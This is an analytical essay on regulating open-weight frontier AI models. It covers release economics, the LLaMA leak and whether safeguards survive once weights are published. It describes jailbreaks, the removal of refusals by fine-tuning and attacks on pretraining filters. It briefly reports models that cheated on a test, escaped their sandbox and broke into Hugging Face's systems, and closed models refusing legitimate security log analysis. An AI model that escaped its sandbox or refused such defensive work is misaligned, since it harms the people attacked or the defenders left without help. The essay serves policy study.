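# Can regulation contain the open release of frontier AI models?

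## Open release and the proliferation dilemma

A large trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and anyone who has the file can run the model without asking permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one is vastly cheaper. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on the most capable systems, concludes that many more people can afford to misuse such a model than to build one.

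An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and users reach it only through a chat page or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests). Frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their day, have mostly been closed, with open-weight models some way behind. The regulatory dispute is about what governments can do when a model with dangerous abilities is about to be released for download or already has been.

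Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use it for any purpose. A downloadable model normally comes without its training data or training code, so outsiders can alter it but cannot rebuild it. Its licence often restricts use too. Lawfare found that the terms of Meta's Llama 3.2 failed to meet the Open Source Definition, the standard text on the matter, in several ways, including a clause that excludes any company with more than 700 million monthly users. The distinction matters less to regulators than to programmers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model, and that licence terms do little once the weights are public. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly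 used its models anyway.

### Degrees of openness

There are several steps between closed and open. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six, from fully closed through staged, hosted and API access to downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) divides the downloadable step again, according to whether the developer checks who is downloading. In order of increasing openness:

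| Step | What users get | What the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Interface for selected users | Answers, after vetting | The weights, usage records, the power to cut a user off | Anthropic's first Mythos model |
| Interface for the public | Answers, sometimes also fine-tuning on the developer's machines | The same | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
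| Gated download | The weights, after approval | A list of recipients and a legal claim against them | Meta's first LLaMA |
| Free download | The weights | A licence that is hard to enforce | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 |
| Fully open | Weights, code and training data | Nothing | BLOOM comes close, with some limits on use |

A developer gives up far more control by releasing a model's weights for download than by offering access through an interface. As Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a developer that keeps the weights in house can update the filters, watch for suspicious use, cancel an account or switch the model off. None of these measures works after a public download. At present, developers mostly choose the level of access themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators administer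 the access tiers instead and sort users by purpose.

Holding the weights also lets people change the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a small set of examples, such as medical notes or texts in a minority language, so that it behaves differently. It can also remove safeguards, the refusals and filters that developers add to prevent misuse. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It does not require the stronger model's weights, so it also works on closed models. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University combined the two techniques by fine-tuning LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost them less than $600.

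A dual-use capability is one that serves both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is the standard example. Maintainers use this skill to repair flaws and criminals use the same skill to break in, so almost any attempt to block the harmful use also hinders the legitimate one.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, on 24 February 2023. Academics, civil society groups, government bodies and industry laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta would decide case by case whether to grant access under a licence that excluded commercial use. On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent link that let people download the weights from one another's computers. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

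Meta sent takedown requests, and both Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, and the code-hosting site GitHub complied. But the requests could not stop people from sharing the model by torrent, which does not depend on a host. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running such models on one's own computer. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the model was available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (US Senate, 2023). They also acknowledged that open models help research and keep a few incumbents from dominating the field.

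To recall LLaMA, Meta would have had to find and delete every copy, on computers whose owners it did not know and in countries whose courts it could not use. A single surviving copy is enough to start the spread again. Copies also run without any connection to the developer. Stanford took its Alpaca model offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions for replicating it stayed on GitHub. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot fix a flaw for all users at once, as the provider of a closed model can. It can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nonetheless rates takedowns a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones.

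Access to LLaMA's weights was restricted, but they leaked within about a week. When a company publishes weights on purpose, anyone can download them without having to get around a restriction.

### The dilemma as an argument

The case for thinking that regulation faces a dilemma here has five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Companies have commercial reasons to publish weights. Özcan and colleagues mention two, giving away one layer of the technology so that others build on it, and raising demand for a company's other products. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of model use in science, treats open release as an industrial strategy. Among papers using a single model family in 2026, it found that 61% of the open-weight choices were Chinese-developed models. The test of this premise is what companies do with their best models, and whether they go on publishing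 once those models are valuable enough to sell.

2. Publication is irreversible. Hardly anyone disputes this. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which argues for openness, grants that released models may be impossible to withdraw. Irreversibility would matter less, however, if safeguards could survive inside the published weights, so research on removing them bears directly on this premise.

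3. Capabilities rise until some of them are dangerous. Part of the evidence is the lag, the time between the first closed model to reach a given level and the first open-weight model to match it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates at under a year. The rest comes from studies of marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow. Marginal risk has a known weakness as a yardstick. If each developer compares its model with the last one published, every step can look acceptable while the total grows large.

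4. One country's restriction leaves developers elsewhere free to release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, give an example involving a company's restraint and not a law. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, to test it further, and deliberately fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how bad it could get. Within weeks of the eventual release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, concludes that no single jurisdiction is likely to contain the spread. The record of export controls and chip limits bears on this, and so does the conduct of other governments, since China has drafted controls of its own.

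5. Restriction has costs. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI requires, according to figures that Gomes cites. For most of the rest, a downloaded model is the main alternative to renting from abroad. Businesses would lose something too: *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that some US firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money. Mozilla figures in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* have 79% of developers building with open models. Direct studies of what this use is worth are few.

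If all five premises hold, a government that restricts its developers gives up benefits to research, competition and access, and may gain little because others release anyway. A government that permits release keeps those benefits, but it cannot take a model back once the model turns out to be dangerous. The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, which is true in some situations and false in others. Simple arithmetic can distinguish these situations.

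### The highest release sets the level

Suppose one could score every model on a single scale of capability. What is available to everyone is then the maximum, over all developers, of what each has released:

P(t) = max { R₁(t), R₂(t), …, Rₙ(t) }

Here Rᵢ(t) is the score of the best model that developer i has published by date t, and P(t) is the public level. P does not depend on the number of cautious companies. Because copies stay in circulation, no Rᵢ ever falls, so P can only rise or stay the same. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) suggests thinking of a "high water mark" instead of a frontier. Leaked and stolen weights count as published. The rule slightly understates the danger, since users can fine-tune a published model or connect it to other tools and so get more out of it than its developer did. It also needs to be applied separately to each capability that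 matters, because the best published model for biology may not be the best for hacking.

Take three imaginary developers, Alder in country X, Birch in country Y and Cedar in country Z, and say that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80. Alder is ready to publish a model that scores 90. Cedar's best release scores 50. Country X now forbids its developers to publish anything above 60. What this achieves depends on Birch:

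| Birch's best release | Public level without the ban | Public level with the ban | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 70 | Falls below the danger line |
| 85 | 90 | 85 | Falls, but stays dangerous |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | None |
| 70 now, 90 in nine months | 90 | 70, then 90 | Nine months' delay |

A ban lowers the public level only if the country's own developer is the sole leader among those who publish, and then only to the runner-up's level or the legal cap, whichever is higher. The same ban in country Z would have no effect in any row, since Cedar never sets the maximum. A ban in country X would also have no effect on a model that Alder had already published. If Birch also stands at 90 and country Y adopts the same cap as country X, the public level drops to 60, which neither country could achieve alone.

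Chinese companies have become particularly important publishers of open-weight models. As long as the best published model is Chinese, an American ban on publication puts the United States in Cedar's position and doesn't change how capable the best published model is. A Chinese ban would lower that capability to the level of the best model published elsewhere.

The rule simplifies by taking the other developers' behaviour as given. Birch might reach 90 sooner by distilling Alder's closed model through its public interface. It might also publish more aggressively to win the customers Alder has left behind.

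### Four meanings of containment

Whether regulation can contain open release depends on what "contain" means, and people in this debate use the word for at least four different aims.

Preventing proliferation means keeping every publicly available model below a dangerous level of capability. Every developer able to build a model above that level has to withhold it indefinitely and keep it from leaking, because a single release or leak anywhere defeats the aim.

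Delay is a more modest goal, and a single country can sometimes achieve it, as in the last row of the table. But delay affects some groups more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models each group of users as seeking a substitute for a restricted model through theft, distillation or a foreign release. If group i finds one at rate λᵢ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λᵢt). Publishing the model therefore adds qᵢe^(−λᵢt) to that group's expected capability at that date, where qᵢ is the model's usefulness to the group. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publication adds 0.39q to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50q to the defenders', so withholding it holds back the defenders more. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and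 1.5 for defenders, the figures become 0.82q and 0.22q, and withholding mainly holds back the adversaries. The rates are assumptions, and much of the policy dispute is in effect a disagreement about them.

Withholding a model's weights makes its capabilities harder, but not impossible, to obtain. An actor without the weights must train a model, distil one, steal one or buy access through intermediaries. That may deter a lone fraudster but will not stop a state from trying. Even after open release, large models need substantial hardware to run. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a small company can afford but which is well beyond an ordinary laptop.

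Narrowing the users means giving a capability only to some people, usually by vetting them and serving the model through an interface. Gated download also restricts access, but much less securely, as Meta found. The maximum rule covers only what everybody can get, so it cannot measure whether these restrictions succeed. Commey considers a hostile state that already holds an equivalent model. Keeping a new model from the public then leaves that state as capable as before and may deprive defenders of a tool. The restriction can still be worthwhile if it keeps the capability from enough opportunistic attackers who have no other source.

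## Why companies release powerful models, and why some stop

Anyone who hopes to restrict open release needs to know why developers publish their models. Although these models are expensive to make, giving them away makes business sense for several kinds of company.

### Who gains from giving a model away

Some companies give models away because they sell a complement, a product that people use alongside the models. When models become cheaper, demand for the complement rises. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews older research on open-source software and finds that this is the most common explanation of why firms release their own code. Nvidia is the clearest case today, since every new model creates demand for its chips (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Cloud companies also benefit because they rent out the machines that models run on. Meta makes its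 money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter (PPC Land), so Zuckerberg could say in 2024 that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access to their models (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Patience (2026) notes in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that open release also saves Meta money, since Meta does not pay to serve people who run its models on their own hardware. The saving matters because Meta plans at least $130 billion of capital spending in 2026 and its free cash flow fell 91% in the second quarter.

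Late entrants release their models for a different reason, to become known. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company founded in 2023, kept its first Kimi model closed. According to Interconnected, the model attracted so few users that the company opened the weights of later generations, which programmers in the United States gradually adopted. Releasing weights also lets a Chinese company reach customers who would never send their data to a system it controls. After one later Kimi release, Moonshot's overseas revenue almost quadrupled and its paying subscribers rose by 170%, according to an internal letter described by SiliconANGLE (2026). Those are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much of the growth came from openness rather than from a better model.

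A company may also hope that other developers will build on its model. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* cites the scholar Widder, who compares this to Lego because outside developers make systems that click into the company's own. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. But a company can easily lose its position as the base others build on. Llama held that position until developers received Llama 4 badly in 2025, and Chinese models then took a large share of downloads.

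The evidence that open release helps companies attract talent is indirect. Habibi cites earlier work that treats open release as a way to demonstrate technical skill, which presumably helps with hiring. Habibi also finds that language-model researchers became significantly more active after Meta released LLaMA. Meta could use their discoveries even if none of them went to work there.

Selling hosting and support is a weak motive for releasing a model's weights, because any cloud company can host the same weights. On the day Moonshot published its Kimi K3 model, seven providers were selling access to it through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. According to BestHub, a site for developers, Chinese clouds undercut the makers of open models with cheap coding subscriptions. Moonshot also lacked the machines to serve its own customers and had to pause new sign-ups. Alibaba,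 which owns China's leading cloud, is much better placed to profit from hosting. Yet it has offered the most advanced version of Qwen only on that cloud and has not published its weights.

### A rule for the decision

These motives fit into a simple rule. A company that cares only about profit publishes a model if

B + A > R + H

B is the gain to the company's other business, and A is the value of adoption, meaning users, reputation and outside improvements. R is the access revenue the company gives up. H is the expected liability, the chance of having to pay for harm multiplied by the amount. It counts only the liability that publication adds, since victims can sue over closed models too. The cost of training does not appear because the company has spent that money either way.

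The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new law makes developers pay for harm done with weights they have published, and each model has a 5% chance per year of contributing to a $6 billion disaster. Expected liability then rises from $10 million to $300 million a year.

| Company | B | A | R | Net gain from publishing, H = 10 | Net gain, H = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader that sells access | 100 | 200 | 2,000 | −1,710 | −2,000 |
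| Little-known follower | 20 | 300 | 100 | +210 | −80 |
| Advertising company | 600 | 200 | 150 | +640 | +350 |

The law does not affect the leader's decision, since the leader was never going to publish. The advertising company still profits from publishing unless its expected liability exceeds $650 million. Only the follower changes its decision, and only if it has enough money to pay the damages. A follower with assets of $1 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, and publishing still leaves it $170 million ahead. Compulsory insurance would solve this problem, but it would not help with followers in countries whose courts ignore the law, and several of the most important publishers of open weights are followers in China.

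Habibi's data support the part of the rule about lost revenue. Major language models that led the best open model by 10 points on a 100-point test were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. Large technology companies were 20% more likely to publish their models than other for-profit developers, as one would expect if their other businesses gain from it. However, Habibi collected the data in January 2024, before Chinese companies became leading publishers of open models.

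Habibi's theoretical model also predicts that mid-sized firms publish the most, where size means a firm's share of all the products that could use an AI model. A firm with few such products wants immediate revenue from selling access, and a firm with nearly all of them has little to gain from outside help. Moonshot, which is small but publishes its largest models, fits this prediction poorly. It probably publishes them because an unknown company has little access revenue to lose.

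Xu and colleagues study what happens when a customer can leave. In their model a developer sets a fee and a degree of openness, a second firm adapts the model for its own product, and a rival model arrives later. Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes the rival cheaper to adopt. Experience works in the developer's favour, because what the customer has learned about one model is partly useless for another. The developer then has three strategies:

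- If experience counts for little, the customer will leave anyway. The developer opens fully and charges a high fee while it can.
- If experience counts for more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer.
- If experience counts for a great deal, the developer cuts its fee so that the customer gets used to the model, and can afford to be more open again.

A law that requires full openness can backfire when a developer charges a low fee to build loyalty. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it raises the fee, and the customer may do less with the model than before. The problem can disappear if experience with the model carries over to other models. This argument is theoretical, with no estimates, and its "openness" covers documentation and tools as well as weights. Still, it gives reason to expect developers to respond to openness rules by changing their prices. They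 can also adjust how open their models are. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines developers whose partly open models fall short of a legal definition of open source.

### Meta's reversal, twice

Meta was the best-known advocate of open weights for about three years. On 8 April 2026 it announced Muse Spark (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*), but this time it did not release the weights.

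Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, gives reasons for caution about publishing model weights. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model would help people make them. The safeguards that lowered the rating included monitoring for persistent misuse and suspicious patterns over time, which Meta can do only while people use the model on its machines. Meta also did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed users would not have the weights. The tests therefore supported the release Meta made, but could not have justified offering the same model for download.

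Meta's commercial position was also changing. In July it opened a paid interface for Muse Spark 1.1, the first time it had charged businesses for access to one of its models, Quartz (2026) reported. Meta now had some access revenue to lose, though probably not much, because it was charging low prices to win customers. A million output tokens (fragments of words) cost $4.25, compared with $25 to $50 for the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models that *Meta Sparks A Price War* compares.

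On 5 August Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, again with closed weights. Five days later it published a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions, and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Patience thinks a reversal within a working week looks more like a reaction than a strategy. Publishing Glimmer cost Meta almost no revenue, since good free models of that size already existed. Meta did give up data, because it cannot learn from conversations on other people's computers. In return it gained a presence on personal computers, where an AI assistant can get access to files and calendars that Apple and Google withhold from outside apps on phones.

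The change also had a political side. Zuckerberg published a long letter the same day, asking Washington to leave foreign open models unrestricted and to protect distillation, which Meta had used to make Glimmer from Muse Spark. The letter used the phrase "balance of power" 23 times, by PPC Land's count, and never mentioned advertising. Fortune (2026) expected the company to use its openness as an argument for government support.

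Meta kept its promise on 15 October by releasing Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it received extra safety training because of the open release and met the thresholds of the company's risk framework. Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report, which is the wrong order for a release that nobody can reverse. The licence is narrower than Glimmer's, with commercial terms that let "many developers" use the model for free.

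OpenAI has been steadier. It published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 on 5 August 2025 but kept its flagship models closed. Google takes a similar approach, publishing its smaller Gemma models. This fits the rule, which applies to each model separately, so even a market leader can publish a model that few customers would have paid for.

### Kimi K3 and the paid licence

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) compares its licence with that of Kimi K2, from July 2025, which required only that very large commercial products display the model's name. Under the new licence, if a company sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot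 before any commercial use. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud provider that resells models exceeds it. Companies that use K3 only internally should still be able to use it for free.

In early talks, Moonshot has been asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from hosting K3, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. A share that large can determine whether a company publishes its model or keeps it closed. Suppose the follower in the table becomes popular, and publishing now costs it $400 million in access revenue instead of $100 million. At the original liability, it would lose $90 million by publishing, so it would keep the model closed. If hosts earn $500 million from the model and pay it 30%, it receives $150 million and gains $60 million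 by publishing.

The contracts also make Moonshot easier to regulate. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, argues that courts might not let the US government prohibit the use of downloaded weights, which could count as information. But an American cloud company that signs a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot is plainly doing business with it, and the government has established ways to block business with foreign companies. The US Treasury Secretary has already suggested blacklisting Moonshot. That would affect the large hosts, but people who already have the weights could keep using them.

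### Whether incentives now favour closing

Rising training costs give companies a reason to stop releasing their models openly, and successful companies have more revenue from paid access to protect. Moonshot expects to go public soon, which will bring investors who want to see income. Alibaba's cloud-only Qwen and Meta's closed launches also suggest a move away from open release.

However, Meta did come back, and Moonshot published its largest model within two weeks. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research showing that open-weight models and their developers have multiplied faster than their closed counterparts since 2023. These counts are limited evidence, because one very capable model matters more for misuse than a hundred small ones.

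Companies seem to be moving towards conditional release more than towards closing their models. They sell a new model themselves first, publish it later or publish a smaller one, and try to charge the big hosts. This gives regulators a little more time between launch and publication, though for Kimi K3 the gap was only eleven days. Regulators can't rely on commercial pressure to keep dangerous models private, because a company with a large enough complementary business will go on publishing, and so will any newcomer that needs attention.

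### The July 2026 letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, while policymakers in Washington were debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first tweet.

The signatories argue that AI needs a shared foundation like open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They say that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition among model makers, cloud providers and chip companies then lowers costs. Customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

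On safety, the letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be hacked. If a few closed models hold most of the capability, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for flaws and develop safeguards.

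They ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also want it to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction of value from closed models, and to use targeted legal and commercial measures against the latter.

The letter is strongest on competition and customer control. Its comparison with open-source software is weaker, because programmers can read source code and find a flaw in it, whereas outsiders can test a model's weights but can't simply read billions of numbers. The signatories' preference for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is a harder problem. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a product that a company can withdraw, but if the weights are published, other people will already have copies by then.

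The State of AI names the original 25. Most of them fall into these groups:

| Business | Launch signatories | What open models do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | Create demand for hardware |
| Cloud and business software | Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, ServiceNow, Box, CrowdStrike | Supply cheap models to host or build into products |
| Open-weight models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs | Are their own products, or some of them |
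| Tools and services for using models | Hugging Face, Replit, Perplexity, Arena | Give them more to host, test or build on |
| Venture capital | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Emergence Capital | Lower the costs of the start-ups they fund |
| Open-source organisations | Mozilla, the Linux Foundation | Advance the cause they exist for |

Some of the requests would also help the signatories directly. If the government pays for more computing power, for example, much of the money will go to companies that sell chips and cloud services.

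OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not on the list of signatories at first. TechRadar noted that OpenAI had then signed but Google had not. Google followed by Monday 27 July. Amazon also joined, and the list grew to more than 230 names, including Uber, Siemens and Comcast, which mostly buy AI rather than sell it. Anthropic has not appeared on the published lists.

OpenAI signed the letter despite its concerns about open models. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI had also warned against distillation. The letter leaves room for action against unlawful extraction and commits nobody to publish anything, so OpenAI could sign it without losing revenue. Google had something to gain because it sells cloud services.

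### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that the closed laboratories want restrictions to protect their sales. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* said the three absent companies would gain most from a crackdown. The suspicion has some theoretical support. In Habibi's model, a company with a large lead over the best open model may profit from making the open-source community less efficient, because that slows its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic are also both preparing to sell shares to the public, and free substitutes for their products would reduce their profit margins.

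An OpenAI spokesperson replied that advances in Chinese open-weight models were "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly and get powerful tools to defenders. The company had not said how this framework would treat open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for caution because a developer gives up control of a model by publishing it.

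The charge of self-interest does not answer Amodei's argument, since the July letter concedes its main premise. The commercial interest is also less one-sided than critics suggest. Axios notes that restrictions on open models could hurt the closed laboratories too, by raising the cost of AI and slowing its adoption. Anthropic also endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests of models every six months and let the state sue companies that failed to comply. The bill would bind Anthropic too, which counts against a purely selfish motive, although large companies can usually bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

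Self-interest predicts the other camp's position just as well. In September, Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" that some laboratories train more advanced models without releasing them (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*). Meta's own Muse Spark models were still closed at the time. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future had called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" but agreed that open-source AI is important (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

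Both camps can cite an incident in July, when OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test escaped their sandbox, the sealed test environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. The attack shows how much damage capable models can do, but it is little evidence about open weights in particular because the models belonged to a closed developer. The refusals are better evidence for the letter's claim about defenders. Closed developers could partly address this problem by giving vetted security teams access with fewer refusals, though a team would still depend on another company's permission during an attack.

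## Which safeguards survive release

Open weights are contentious partly because only some of a model's safeguards come with the file people download. The others run around the model, on the developer's machines.

| Safeguard | In a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer sees requests and can spot suspicious patterns | Ends, except where a hosting company watches its own customers |
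| Filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Users can leave them out |
| Account bans | The developer cuts a user off | End, since running a copy takes no account |
| Withdrawal | The developer replaces a faulty model for everyone | Ends for copies already made |
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Stays in the weights until someone removes it |
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the dangerous material | Lasts until someone supplies it |

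*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives an example of why being able to withdraw a model matters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do this with the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

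Safeguards on closed models can also be broken. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. These prompts defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, but the companies can patch their models. The same article describes a test by another nonprofit, SaferAI, in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking part of the test.

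Anyone who holds a published model's weights can easily remove its refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 open-weight models and scored from 0 to 1 how fully each one answered harmful requests afterwards. Every model, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 in its worst case, with at most a 10% drop on a test of general ability.

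Refusal training fails in this way because it changes how a model responds but leaves most of what the model has learned in place. Researchers have therefore turned to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A model trained without material on a subject can provide little information about it, even after its refusals are removed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology that could help with weapons. A keyword search flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list, and a small classifier then judged the flagged documents. This filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training took. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

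They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous biology. The filtered models did far worse on these questions and no worse on unrelated subjects. Next, they attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the missing material (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

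Even if undoing this filter takes ten times as long, it still doesn't take very long. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that it costs under $100 if the attacker already has suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues think getting those texts may be the main obstacle. The harmless dataset and tests they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would presumably be harder to assemble.

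An attacker can also skip the retraining and give the model the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. An extra safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, blocked this, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied text. It is unclear how much this matters. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. But Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than novices, and they know of no test of whether a large model without the expertise is also worse at searching.

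Filtering training data more precisely makes it more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite earlier worries that they could not.

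Maiwald and colleagues found the same growth in models trained on proteins, which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded all viral proteins. The largest became clearly worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but stayed about as good on everything else. Training it on the missing proteins restored the ability for less than $80 of computing time. Those proteins are mostly in public databases, so the data are easy to obtain.

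Filtering can also fail. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter matter a good deal, and complain that developers rarely publish them. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that size.

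### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also train a model to resist later attempts to change it. Some methods simulate attacks during training and reward the model for withstanding them. Others, known as unlearning, try to remove knowledge of a subject from a model that has already been trained.

Casper and colleagues note that inventors of a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, and then another group breaks it within a few hundred steps. The inventors choose which attacks to test, and a defence that works against one attack setting may fail against another. Methods that withstand more training tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching a model false biology, but this often raised its score on the dangerous questions.

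The most promising recent result moves the resistance into pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then used some of them in reverse: after every 50 ordinary steps, one step adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters the figures were:

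| Defence | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The last figure is 20 times the first, compared with a threefold advantage in the smallest model, so the trend is encouraging. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the model had trained on. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, the suppressed model also lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions.

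### Modules that a developer can delete

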